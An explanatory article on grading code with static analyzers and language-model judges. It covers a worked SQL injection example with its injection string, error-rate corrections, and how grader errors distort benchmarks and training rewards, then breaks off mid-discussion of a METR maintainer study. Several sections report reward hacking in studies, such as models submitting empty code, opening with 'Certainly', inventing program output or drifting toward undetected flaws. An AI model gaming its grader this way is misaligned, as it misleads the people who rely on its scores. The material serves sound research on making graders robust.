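# Static analyzers and language-model judges as graders of code quality beyond tests

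## How static analyzers and language-model judges grade code

Researchers mostly score coding models, the language models that write computer programs, by running the generated program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. Passing these tests shows that the code did what it was asked to do in the cases tried. It is weak evidence that the code is secure or that another programmer could safely change it later. Code that passes may still not be mergeable, meaning good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

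Static analyzers and language-model judges are automatic graders meant to assess what tests leave out. A static analyzer is a program that inspects source code without running it and reports places that match its rules. Each report, called an alert, names a rule and a line of code. A language-model judge is a language model asked to score, compare or accept code, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Both cost far less than an expert reviewer, but both make mistakes. Whether to use their grades to rank or train coding models depends on how often they err and in which direction.

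### A search function that passes its tests

Take a web application with a page for looking up users:

```python
def search_page(request):
    rows = find_users(connection.cursor(), request.GET["username"])
    return render(request, "results.html", {"rows": rows})

def find_users(cursor, username):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE username = '" + username + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
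    return cursor.fetchall()
```

`search_page` handles the web request and picks out the username the visitor typed. `find_users` joins that text into a query in SQL, the language of most databases, and runs it. The tests search for one user who exists and one who does not, and they pass because both searches return the right rows.

The function is still open to SQL injection, which is entry 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE-89* shows that a very similar query behaves correctly only if the input contains no single quote. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user's email address. The usual repair is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the query text and the username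 separately and the database never interprets the username as SQL. The repaired function and the original return identical rows for ordinary usernames, so the tests cannot distinguish them.

### What the analyzers do with it

The simplest analyzers match patterns against the syntax tree, the nested structure into which a compiler or interpreter parses a program. The first line of `find_users` appears in that tree as an assignment whose right-hand side is a sum of a string, a variable and another string. Bandit, a security checker for Python, runs its rules over this tree. Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* (2020) explains that Semgrep, which covers many languages, parses both the rule and the code and looks for the rule's tree inside the code's tree. Line breaks and spacing therefore make no difference, and a comment that mentions SQL does not trigger an alert.

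Bandit's rule for this weakness, *B608*, flags any SQL-like string that the program assembles from pieces. It flags `find_users` with low confidence. The confidence would have been medium if the programmer had written the joined string directly inside the call to `execute`. Semgrep's *string-formatted-query*, a comparable rule for Go, also carries a low-confidence label, and its message is a request for the developer to audit the call and make sure that outside data cannot alter the query.

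Those labels matter when someone turns alerts into a grade. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) count a program as flagged if an analyzer raises at least one alert, but they ignore Bandit alerts below medium severity or medium confidence. Under that setting, Bandit would pass `find_users` as it stands but flag it if its first two lines were merged into one, although the danger is the same in both versions.

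Taint analysis checks whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without passing through a step that makes it safe. The input's starting point is called the source, the dangerous operation is the sink, and the step that makes the input safe is a sanitizer. CodeQL, the analyzer behind GitHub's code scanning, does this analysis in three stages, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*. It extracts the code into a database that holds the syntax tree and graphs of the program's data flow and control flow, runs queries against the database, and converts the results into alerts.

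Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. It would lose the username at the plus sign, where the program builds a new string from it. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, taint tracking also links values to those derived from them, so the joined string is tainted too. In the search function, the path runs from `request.GET` to the argument `username`, then to `query`, and then to `cursor.execute`. Following the value from one function to the other requires global data flow, which takes more computing time than analysis within a single function. CodeQL's Python query for this weakness, GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, is written to report such paths.

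The pattern approach and the taint approach can disagree about real code. In the CodeQL GitHub issue *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user complained that Bandit flagged a function that builds an SQL string while CodeQL raised nothing. A respondent replied that a function that only builds and returns a string is safe on its own, because an injection needs user-controlled data in the string and a place where the program executes it. After the user posted more of the code, the respondent also found that CodeQL had no model of Pandas, the data-analysis library involved. When a taint analyzer gives no warning, it can thus mean that no dangerous path exists or that the path crosses a library the analyzer has no model of, and the output doesn't show which.

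Semgrep also has a taint mode, in which the rule's author lists patterns for sources, sinks and sanitizers. The basic mode follows data only within one function, according to Semgrep's *Taint analysis*, and Semgrep sells cross-function analysis as part of its Pro product. The basic mode would miss the search function, since the source is in `search_page` and the sink is in `find_users`. A rule author could avoid this by treating every function argument as a source, but the rule would then also flag functions that only ever receive fixed text.

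MyPy is a type checker for Python. Without running the program, it reports places where code uses a value of the wrong type, such as adding the number 1 to a string. By default it skips functions that have no type annotations (declarations such as `username: str`), according to MyPy's *Getting started*, so it reports nothing about `find_users`. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses MyPy to measure maintainability and counts missing annotations as defects, so the function would fail by that measure. Adding the annotations clears the alert but leaves the injection vulnerability in place, because joining two strings is not a type error.

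### What a language-model judge does with it

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, defines judging by a language model as a function of four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the code, and optionally a reference solution. The judge returns a verdict and may add an explanation and suggestions.

In point-wise judging, the model grades one program by itself. Asked to rate the security of `find_users` from 1 to 5, a competent judge might answer 1 and give the joined string as the reason. The verdict can also be yes or no, as when Lunghi and colleagues ask their judge whether a program contains a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two programs, such as the joined and parameterized versions. In list-wise judging, it ranks more than two. A judge that compares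 programs does not have to decide what a 3 means, but it picks a winner even when every candidate is insecure.

A rubric breaks the opinion into separately scored criteria. Suppose one gives 5 points for returning the right rows, 2 for resisting injection, 2 for readable code and 1 for following the project's conventions. The original `find_users` is tidy and gets 8 out of 10. A parameterized version with cryptic variable names that ignores the conventions gets 7, so the insecure function wins. These criteria are weighted, so points on one can make up for a failure on another. A program that fails a blocking criterion fails overall, whatever its other scores. If resisting injection were a blocking criterion, the parameterized version would win, but a single mistaken verdict on injection would reject a sound program instead of taking off 2 points.

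Judges and analyzers differ in how repeatable their results are and in what information they can use. Semgrep stresses that its tool is deterministic, meaning that the same code, rules and analyses always give the same findings. Language models behind a commercial interface generally are not deterministic, even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove deliberate randomness, so Lunghi and colleagues ran each experiment on such models three times. A judge can use anything in its prompt, including a plain-English description of the application's purpose, whereas an analyzer uses its rules. But a judge that receives only `find_users`, without `search_page`, has to guess whether the username comes from a stranger.

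### A false alarm and a miss

Now let the programmer keep the joined string but add a helper:

```python
def plain(username):
    if not (username.isascii() and username.isalnum()):
        raise ValueError("letters and digits only")
    return username
```

`search_page` passes the visitor's text through `plain`, a home-made sanitizer, before it calls `find_users`. The sanitizer is adequate because it lets no quotation marks through, so the injection fails. If the application has only issued usernames made of letters and digits, legitimate searches still work.

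Bandit's pattern still matches because the line that joins the string has not changed. A taint analyzer will normally flag the code too. `plain` returns the text it was given, so the analyzer still treats that text as tainted unless a rule lists `plain` as a sanitizer. MITRE warns that static analysis may fail to recognise proper validation, and Semgrep's 2020 article describes developers' own sanitizers as a never-ending struggle for such tools.

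The project's developers can declare the helper safe. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) announced that developers can do this in a configuration file instead of writing custom CodeQL code. They can mark a function whose output counts as safe for a given weakness, or a yes-or-no check that guards a branch of the program. Semgrep's rules accept a pattern for the same purpose. With either tool, the taint then stops at `plain` whatever the function's body contains, so the alert stays off even if a later edit removes the check. Semgrep also has a broader option that treats the output of function calls as safe by default, which would clear this alert but also one on a helper that does nothing.

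The opposite error appears if we remove the helper and fix the query with parameters. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL now have no injection to report, and the code is analyzer-clean, meaning that the analyzers raise no alert on it. But the code never checks who is making the request, so any visitor can look up any user's email address, one name at a time. This flaw is called missing authorization. The first example in MITRE's *CWE-862* has the same flaw, in a query over an employee table that avoids SQL injection but never confirms that the person sending it may see the records.

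MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness here, and adding a rule would not solve the problem. A rule that flagged every query without a permission check would also flag queries on pages meant for everyone, and the code may not show whether this particular table is confidential. A language-model judge could catch the omission if its prompt stated that only administrators may search, but without that statement it would have no more basis than the analyzer for applying that policy.

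A grader's errors are judged against a reference standard, such as expert labels, security tests, or a working exploit. A **false alarm** is an objection to code that is sound by that standard, as with `plain`. A **miss** is a pass for code that is defective by that standard, as with the absent permission check. The more common term "false positive" is ambiguous. In writing about analyzers, including MITRE's, an alert is the positive result, so a false positive is a false alarm. Some benchmark papers instead count a passing verdict as the positive result, so a false positive is a miss.

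### Counting the errors

Lunghi and colleagues report enough figures to reconstruct a full set of counts. They gave DeepSeek-V4.1-flash 73 Python tasks three times each and obtained 211 working programs. Semgrep and Bandit flagged code, and a language-model judge served as the reference standard.

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 (false alarms) | 189 |
| Not flagged | 6 (misses) | 16 | 22 |
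| Total | 96 | 115 | 211 |

Recall is the share of defective programs that the grader flags, here 90 of 96, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are defective, here 90 of 189, or 48%. That is only slightly above the base rate, the share of all programs in the sample that are defective, which is 96 of 211, or 45%. Someone who picked programs at random would have been right almost as often, because the grader also flags most sound programs. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound programs that it flags, is 99 of 115, or 86%. Recall minus the false-alarm rate gives the separation, also known as Youden's J. Here it is about 0.08, where zero means that the flag carries no information. The high recall comes mostly from flagging nearly everything. The choice of tasks encourages this, since the benchmark includes only those on which an analyzer had flagged a trial solution.

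CodeQL uses the word "precision" more loosely, as a label on each query. Its SQL injection query is labelled "high". René-Corail, who leads GitHub's Security Lab, writes that only queries labelled high or very high run by default, and concedes that an alert which is right in most contexts may be wrong in a particular one. Because the label describes a query in general, it does not predict the share of correct alerts in a given batch of programs, which depends on how common the flaw is in that batch.

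The reference standard can itself be shaky, and kappa measures how shaky. Two engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, independently labelled 50 of the benchmark's programs as secure or not, and they agreed on 33, or 66%. Some of that agreement is luck. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on (0.60 × 0.34) + (0.40 × 0.66), or about 47%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

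κ = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.36

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than they agreed with each other, on 74% and 72% of the programs, so it is a defensible substitute for either. A stricter or more lenient engineer would have split the programs in the table differently from the judge's 96 insecure and 115 secure.

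### Grading to evaluate and grading to train

People use these grades for evaluation and training. In evaluation, they compare models by the share of each model's programs that pass, or decide whether to accept a proposed change. In training, the grade serves as a reward that makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with higher grades.

Yao and colleagues show what the training use looks like in full. Their reward for a program that runs is

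r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function

where r_function is the share of unit tests the program passes, r_quality is 1 if their analyzer detects no defect and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance. A program that does not run gets −1. With α at one half, the original `find_users` earns 0.5 and the parameterized version earns 1, so training pushes towards parameters. An analyzer that checks only for injection also gives the full 1 to the version without a permission check, and the model receives no reason ever to add one. The tests are in the formula because an early attempt without them failed: the model learned to hand in empty code or bare comments, in which an analyzer finds no fault. That is reward hacking, raising the score without improving what the score should measure.

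The effect of a false alarm can depend on how the analyzer is used. A reviewer who gets a false alarm about `plain` can look at the helper and dismiss the alarm. In a benchmark, the same alarm makes a secure program count as insecure. In training, it steers the model away from home-made sanitizers and towards parameterized queries, which many security engineers would welcome. Yao and colleagues deliberately built their analyzer to catch more defects with lower precision, partly so that the model would learn to write code that is easier to reason about. This trade-off looks worse when no recognised alternative exists and the model can silence the alert only by dropping something the task requires.

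An analyzer that guides a model is poorly suited to grading that model's code. If a model trains on an analyzer's alerts, or revises its code in response to them, its code will trigger fewer alerts but will not necessarily be more secure. Lunghi and colleagues call grading with the same analyzer circular and judge security by other means.

### Why security and maintainability are different targets

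Running an attack can sometimes settle whether code is vulnerable. For example, typing `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search page either returns the whole table or does not. If the attack succeeds, the code is vulnerable, even if an analyzer, judge or expert passed it. A failed attack proves less, since a different one might work. Where nobody has built an exploit, the reference standard depends on opinion, with the disagreement that a kappa of 0.36 implies. Still, the question is about the code as it stands today, and an attacker or a tester can often answer it in an afternoon.

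Maintainability has no such test. Suppose three other pages each contain their own copy of the query in `find_users`, and next year the application must also search by email address. Maintainability means how long that change takes and whether the programmer misses one of the copies, but the change hasn't happened yet when the grader scores the code. Graders therefore measure stand-ins. Mypy checks types, and its advertised rationale is that type declarations make code easier to understand and modify. SonarQube, another widely used analyzer, converts its alerts into an estimate of repair time. A judge gives an impression of how readable the code is. Each of these is a forecast of work that other people will do later, and checking it means either waiting for that work or asking experienced developers for their own forecast.

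## What grading errors do to a score and to a training signal

Suppose a coding model writes insecure code 30% of the time, and a grader flags insecure programs with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Out of 1,000 programs, the grader flags 240 of the 300 insecure ones and 140 of the 700 secure ones. A benchmark that counts flagged programs as insecure then reports 38% instead of 30%. In general:

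flagged share = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The same grader would overrate a worse model. If 60% of that model's programs were insecure, the grader would flag only 56%, because misses would outnumber false alarms.

### Correcting a benchmark score

Rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

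Here that is (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula needs estimates of the two error rates, which come from a calibration set, a sample that experts have labelled. Those estimates are uncertain too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval to publish with the corrected figure.

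An accurate grader's scores need little correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a recall of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With those error rates, the correction formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. The study's conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

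The formula divides by the separation, so it becomes unstable when the separation is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, the analyzers had a separation of 0.08 and flagged 90% of programs. With the exact error rates, the formula returns the correct answer of 45%. Underestimating the false-alarm rate by two percentage points would raise the result to 57%, and overestimating it by two points would lower the result to 26%.

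With real data, the correction can produce an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended films existed in a catalogue. One of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of customer transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula can only return zero or less.

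Grading errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose model A writes insecure code 30% of the time and model B 40%. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the gap between their flagged shares is the true gap multiplied by the grader's separation (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate). A separation of 0.6 shrinks the 10-point gap to 6 points, but A still scores better.

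Now suppose A often validates input with home-made helpers, which set off false alarms, while B often leaves out permission checks, which the grader misses. On A's code the grader has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, so it flags 45% of samples. On B's code its recall is 0.6 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1, so it flags 30%. The benchmark wrongly ranks B as safer. Correcting both scores with the average recall of 0.7 and the average false-alarm rate of 0.2 widens the gap in the wrong direction, to 50% for A and 20% for B. Recovering the true rates, 30% for A and 40% for B, requires error rates measured separately on each model's code.

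*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption that one calibration works for every model. It also examines an alternative called PPI++, in which experts label a sample of the tested model's programs. The estimate is the share of the sample that experts label insecure, adjusted according to the difference between the share the judge flags in the sample and the share it flags in the full set. This avoids dividing by the separation, but requires new labels for every new model.

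### Filtering a set of programs

A total can be correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These mostly cancelled, so its overall rate was off by 4 percentage points. Errors don't cancel when someone uses each verdict to decide whether to keep a program.

If 40 of 100 programs are insecure, a grader with a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 flags 20 insecure programs and 6 secure ones. Removing the flagged programs leaves 74, of which 20 are insecure, so the filter lowers the insecure share from 40% to 27% but also discards 6 secure programs. If the recall and the false-alarm rate are both 0.3, the separation is zero. The grader then flags 12 insecure and 18 secure programs, and 28 of the remaining 70 are insecure, so the filter shrinks the set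 but leaves the insecure share at 40%.

If the 20 insecure programs got through by chance, a second independent check of the same quality would remove about 10 of them and 5 of the 54 secure programs, lowering the insecure share to about 17%. If they got through because the analyzer has no rule for their flaw, running it again would change nothing, and it would report that the filtered set contains no insecure code.

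### Using the verdict as a reward

In training, let a program earn 1 if the grader leaves it unflagged and 0 otherwise. A secure program earns 1 unless it sets off a false alarm, so its expected reward is 1 − false-alarm rate. An insecure program earns 1 only if the grader misses it, so its expected reward is 1 − recall. The gap between them is

(1 − false-alarm rate) − (1 − recall) = recall − false-alarm rate

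which is the separation. With the grader from the filtering example, secure code earns 0.9 on average and insecure code 0.5, a gap of 0.4.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several attempts at each task. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt. A random grading error can reward an insecure program and penalize a secure one in the same group, but secure programs still receive higher advantages on average as long as the separation is positive.

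Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the probability that the model produces a bad answer:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, J is the separation and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises, and its size affects only how fast it does so. A separation of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and flipped some of its rewards at random. Accuracy rose when the separation was positive and fell when it was negative.

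The equation also implies that training can't teach a model to write permission checks if it never writes one, because p is then 1 for tasks that need a check and there is no good attempt to reinforce. False alarms also slow the end of training. Once nearly every program is sound, they cause most of the variation in reward, and the share of bad programs falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

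Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger test with Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short Python problems. For each task, they inverted the test results of the whole group of attempts with probability q. This multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 2q, which is also the separation when both error rates equal q. The model scored 0.890 without errors. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The intervals are wide, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points.

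Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. These were single runs, and they don't show which of the judges' errors lowered the scores.

The evidence is less reassuring when the same mistake recurs every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a claim that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 9% lower accuracy than training on correct ones.

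Researchers checked 600 exercises in translating questions into SQL and corrected the 372 that contained human errors. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake whenever the model makes it, so averaging over attempts doesn't remove the error.

### Correcting the reward

The formula for correcting a benchmark score also works on single rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

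corrected reward = (reward − miss rate) / separation

The miss rate is 1 − recall. With a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, an unflagged program gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.25 and a flagged one gets −1.25. Secure programs then average 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1, and insecure ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after those steps. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-alarm rate. In the example, the forward correction gives unflagged programs a weight of 0.1 and flagged ones −0.9, so the average weight is zero for secure programs and −0.4 for insecure ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives another correction that is exact for a variant of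 GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and approximate for GRPO itself.

In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the false-alarm rate depended on the format of the answer, so the separation was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. Although both values are positive, training without correction lowered average accuracy from the untrained model's 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. A positive separation therefore does not guarantee that a practical training run will improve the model when errors follow a pattern.

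Zhu and Kang got a worse result from the forward correction. When they made half of the reference answers wrong, neither that correction nor four other modifications to training did better than ordinary GRPO. The wrong answers came from the model they then trained, so it was already likely to make those mistakes. An average error rate does not identify which answers the grader wrongly accepts.

### When the model can seek out the errors

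*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error as error that depends only on whether an answer is right, and systematic error as error that also depends on the task and on what the model wrote. When a grader's errors are systematic, its error rates can change during training, because the model may produce more of whatever the grader gets wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 programs, 20 of the 40 insecure ones could have an SQL injection and the other 20 could lack a permission check. Suppose a judge flags every program with an injection, none that lack the check, and a random one in ten of the secure programs. Its recall is still 0.5 and its separation 0.4. But secure code receives 0.9 on average and code without the check receives 1, so the separation between those two kinds of code is −0.1.

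Suppose training multiplies each kind's share by e^(β × expected reward) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The resulting mix maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

| Strength of optimization (β) | Secure | SQL injection | No permission check | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.74 |
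| 2 | 68% | 4% | 28% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.97 |

The reward rises throughout, while the share of secure programs rises and then falls to less than half its starting value. The judge's recall drops from 0.5 to almost zero because the only insecure programs left are those it can't detect.

Without the small false-alarm rate, secure code and code without the check would both earn 1, so training would remove the injections and then stop at 75% secure. The same would happen if the false alarms followed a pattern that the model could learn to avoid.

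Egashira and colleagues observed these outcomes in arithmetic experiments, where they could build errors into an otherwise perfect grader. Systematic false alarms only delayed learning. Even when the grader rejected every answer written in English, accuracy improved after one model learned to answer in Chinese and another fooled the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

Training suffered lasting harm when the grader systematically accepted wrong answers. When it accepted answers that were close but not correct, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word, still reasoned mostly correctly, and levelled off below its potential. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to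 nearly zero.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already shows the behaviour that the error rewards and whether that behaviour tends to accompany right answers. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the training results. When they halved the range of accepted near-answers so that it lay only above or only below the true value, the initial miss rate fell but the training results got worse.

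They name static analyzers and language-model judges as graders likely to make systematic errors, but they tested neither on code. The description seems to fit analyzers, because an analyzer that doesn't recognize a flaw will miss it every time.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

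- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus random noise, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve. A program 4 points above average in score is then, on average, only 2 points above average in quality.
- **Extremal:** optimization moves into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In the table above, the judge's recall was accurate for the original mix of programs but not for the later ones.
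- **Causal:** someone changes the score without changing the goal. Splitting the SQL assignment over two lines lowers Bandit's confidence and leaves the injection in place.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Any imperfect measure produces the regressional effect, which makes selection less useful but not harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as the easiest to handle, since one can discount high scores in advance, and the extremal effect as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can damage the goal rather than merely fail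 to advance it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

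The two-room proxy is no longer safe when policies can be random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the uncounted kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better robot lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. Language models choose their words at random, so the case with random policies is closer to theirs.

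### Three demands on a grader

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, sets out three requirements for a grader of coding models. Scalability means the grader uses few enough resources to run throughout training. Faithfulness is how well its verdict reflects what the user wanted. Robustness means the verdict stays reliable on varied and adversarial inputs as the model being trained gets stronger.

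The team judges that most graders meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale. By these criteria, static analyzers are like unit tests, scalable but narrow. Their robustness varies by rule, because a model can more easily rearrange code to evade a rule that matches patterns than defeat one that traces how data moves through the program.

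### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Skalse and colleagues prove that some change would raise the score and lower the true reward, but not that training will find that change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The Qwen team cites them when it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

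*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes hacking to compressing a rich goal into a simple score, which strong optimization then exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that compression alone isn't enough to cause hacking, because a single number can still rank every answer correctly for a particular task. Hacking occurs when the score omits or misjudges something and the optimizer can exploit it.

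Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the most explicit case that reward hacking is inevitable. They adapt an economic model of employees whose pay depends on only some of their duties. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the grader covers only some of them, that training responds to the grader, and that the AI model has limited effort to divide. Under these assumptions, the AI model puts less than the ideal effort into the dimensions the grader leaves out.

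Suppose permission checks and resistance to injection matter equally, but only resistance to injection earns a reward, so training leaves permission checks with half as much weight. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 80% of its effort into resisting injection and 20% into permission checks, though an even split would be best.

That is a shortfall from the ideal, not necessarily a decline. If the untrained model spent 5 of its 10 units of effort on permission checks, and training raised the total to 40, the 20% share would be 8 units. Permission checks would improve, though less than they could have. The argument also depends on the two qualities competing for effort, which is plausible for a long project with limited compute but less so for a permission check that takes one line.

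*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts optimizing a proxy as hacking only if it leaves the true reward below that of the policy the trainer started from. By that definition, with the same judge, the table's mix at β = 2 is an improvement and its mix at β = 20 is hacking.

Stopping early can therefore prevent the harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. If quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. A trainer who wants to stop there needs a measure of quality other than the grader's score, which keeps rising past that point.

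Updating the grader changes which code is rewarded. If the trainer adds a reliable test for permission checks at β = 10, only the secure half of the mix still earns reward. The longer the trainer waits, the smaller the share of secure code left to reinforce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimizing a proxy repaired with feedback can't leave the true reward below that of the reference policy. The model may still find weaknesses in the repaired proxy that don't push the true reward below that level. The Qwen team concludes that graders must develop alongside the models they train, and reports that added monitoring sharply reduced hacking in its own runs.

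Occasional access to an accurate grader can also be enough for a training run to recover. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader at one step in ten, runs that had previously stalled mostly recovered. Runs heading for collapse needed it at every second step. In most cases the model kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty grader but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader came to accept nearly everything, right or wrong, even as the model's real accuracy improved.

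## How far human reviewers agree about code quality

When researchers check a grader against human labels, mistakes in the labels count against the grader. Suppose half the programs in a sample are sound and each reviewer independently reaches the right verdict with probability a. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Chance agreement is one half, so their kappa is (2a − 1)². A perfect grader agrees with either reviewer with probability a, so its kappa is 2a − 1, the square root of the reviewers' kappa.

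The two engineers who labelled programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.36. If the programs were split evenly between two labels, and the engineers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right 80% of the time. A perfect grader would then have a kappa of only 0.6 with either engineer, and 0.79 with the majority vote of three such reviewers. A grader that copied one engineer's labels, including the mistakes, would have a kappa of 1 with that engineer and look better than the perfect grader.

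The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that reviewers make mistakes independently. Either assumption may be false when the question is whether a project should merge a change.

### Maintainers reviewing AI-written patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge code that has passed its tests. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch, a set of code changes, and tests check whether it resolves the issue.

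METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, submitted as pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

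Present-day maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once accepted all of them. Most of the disagreements were about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there.

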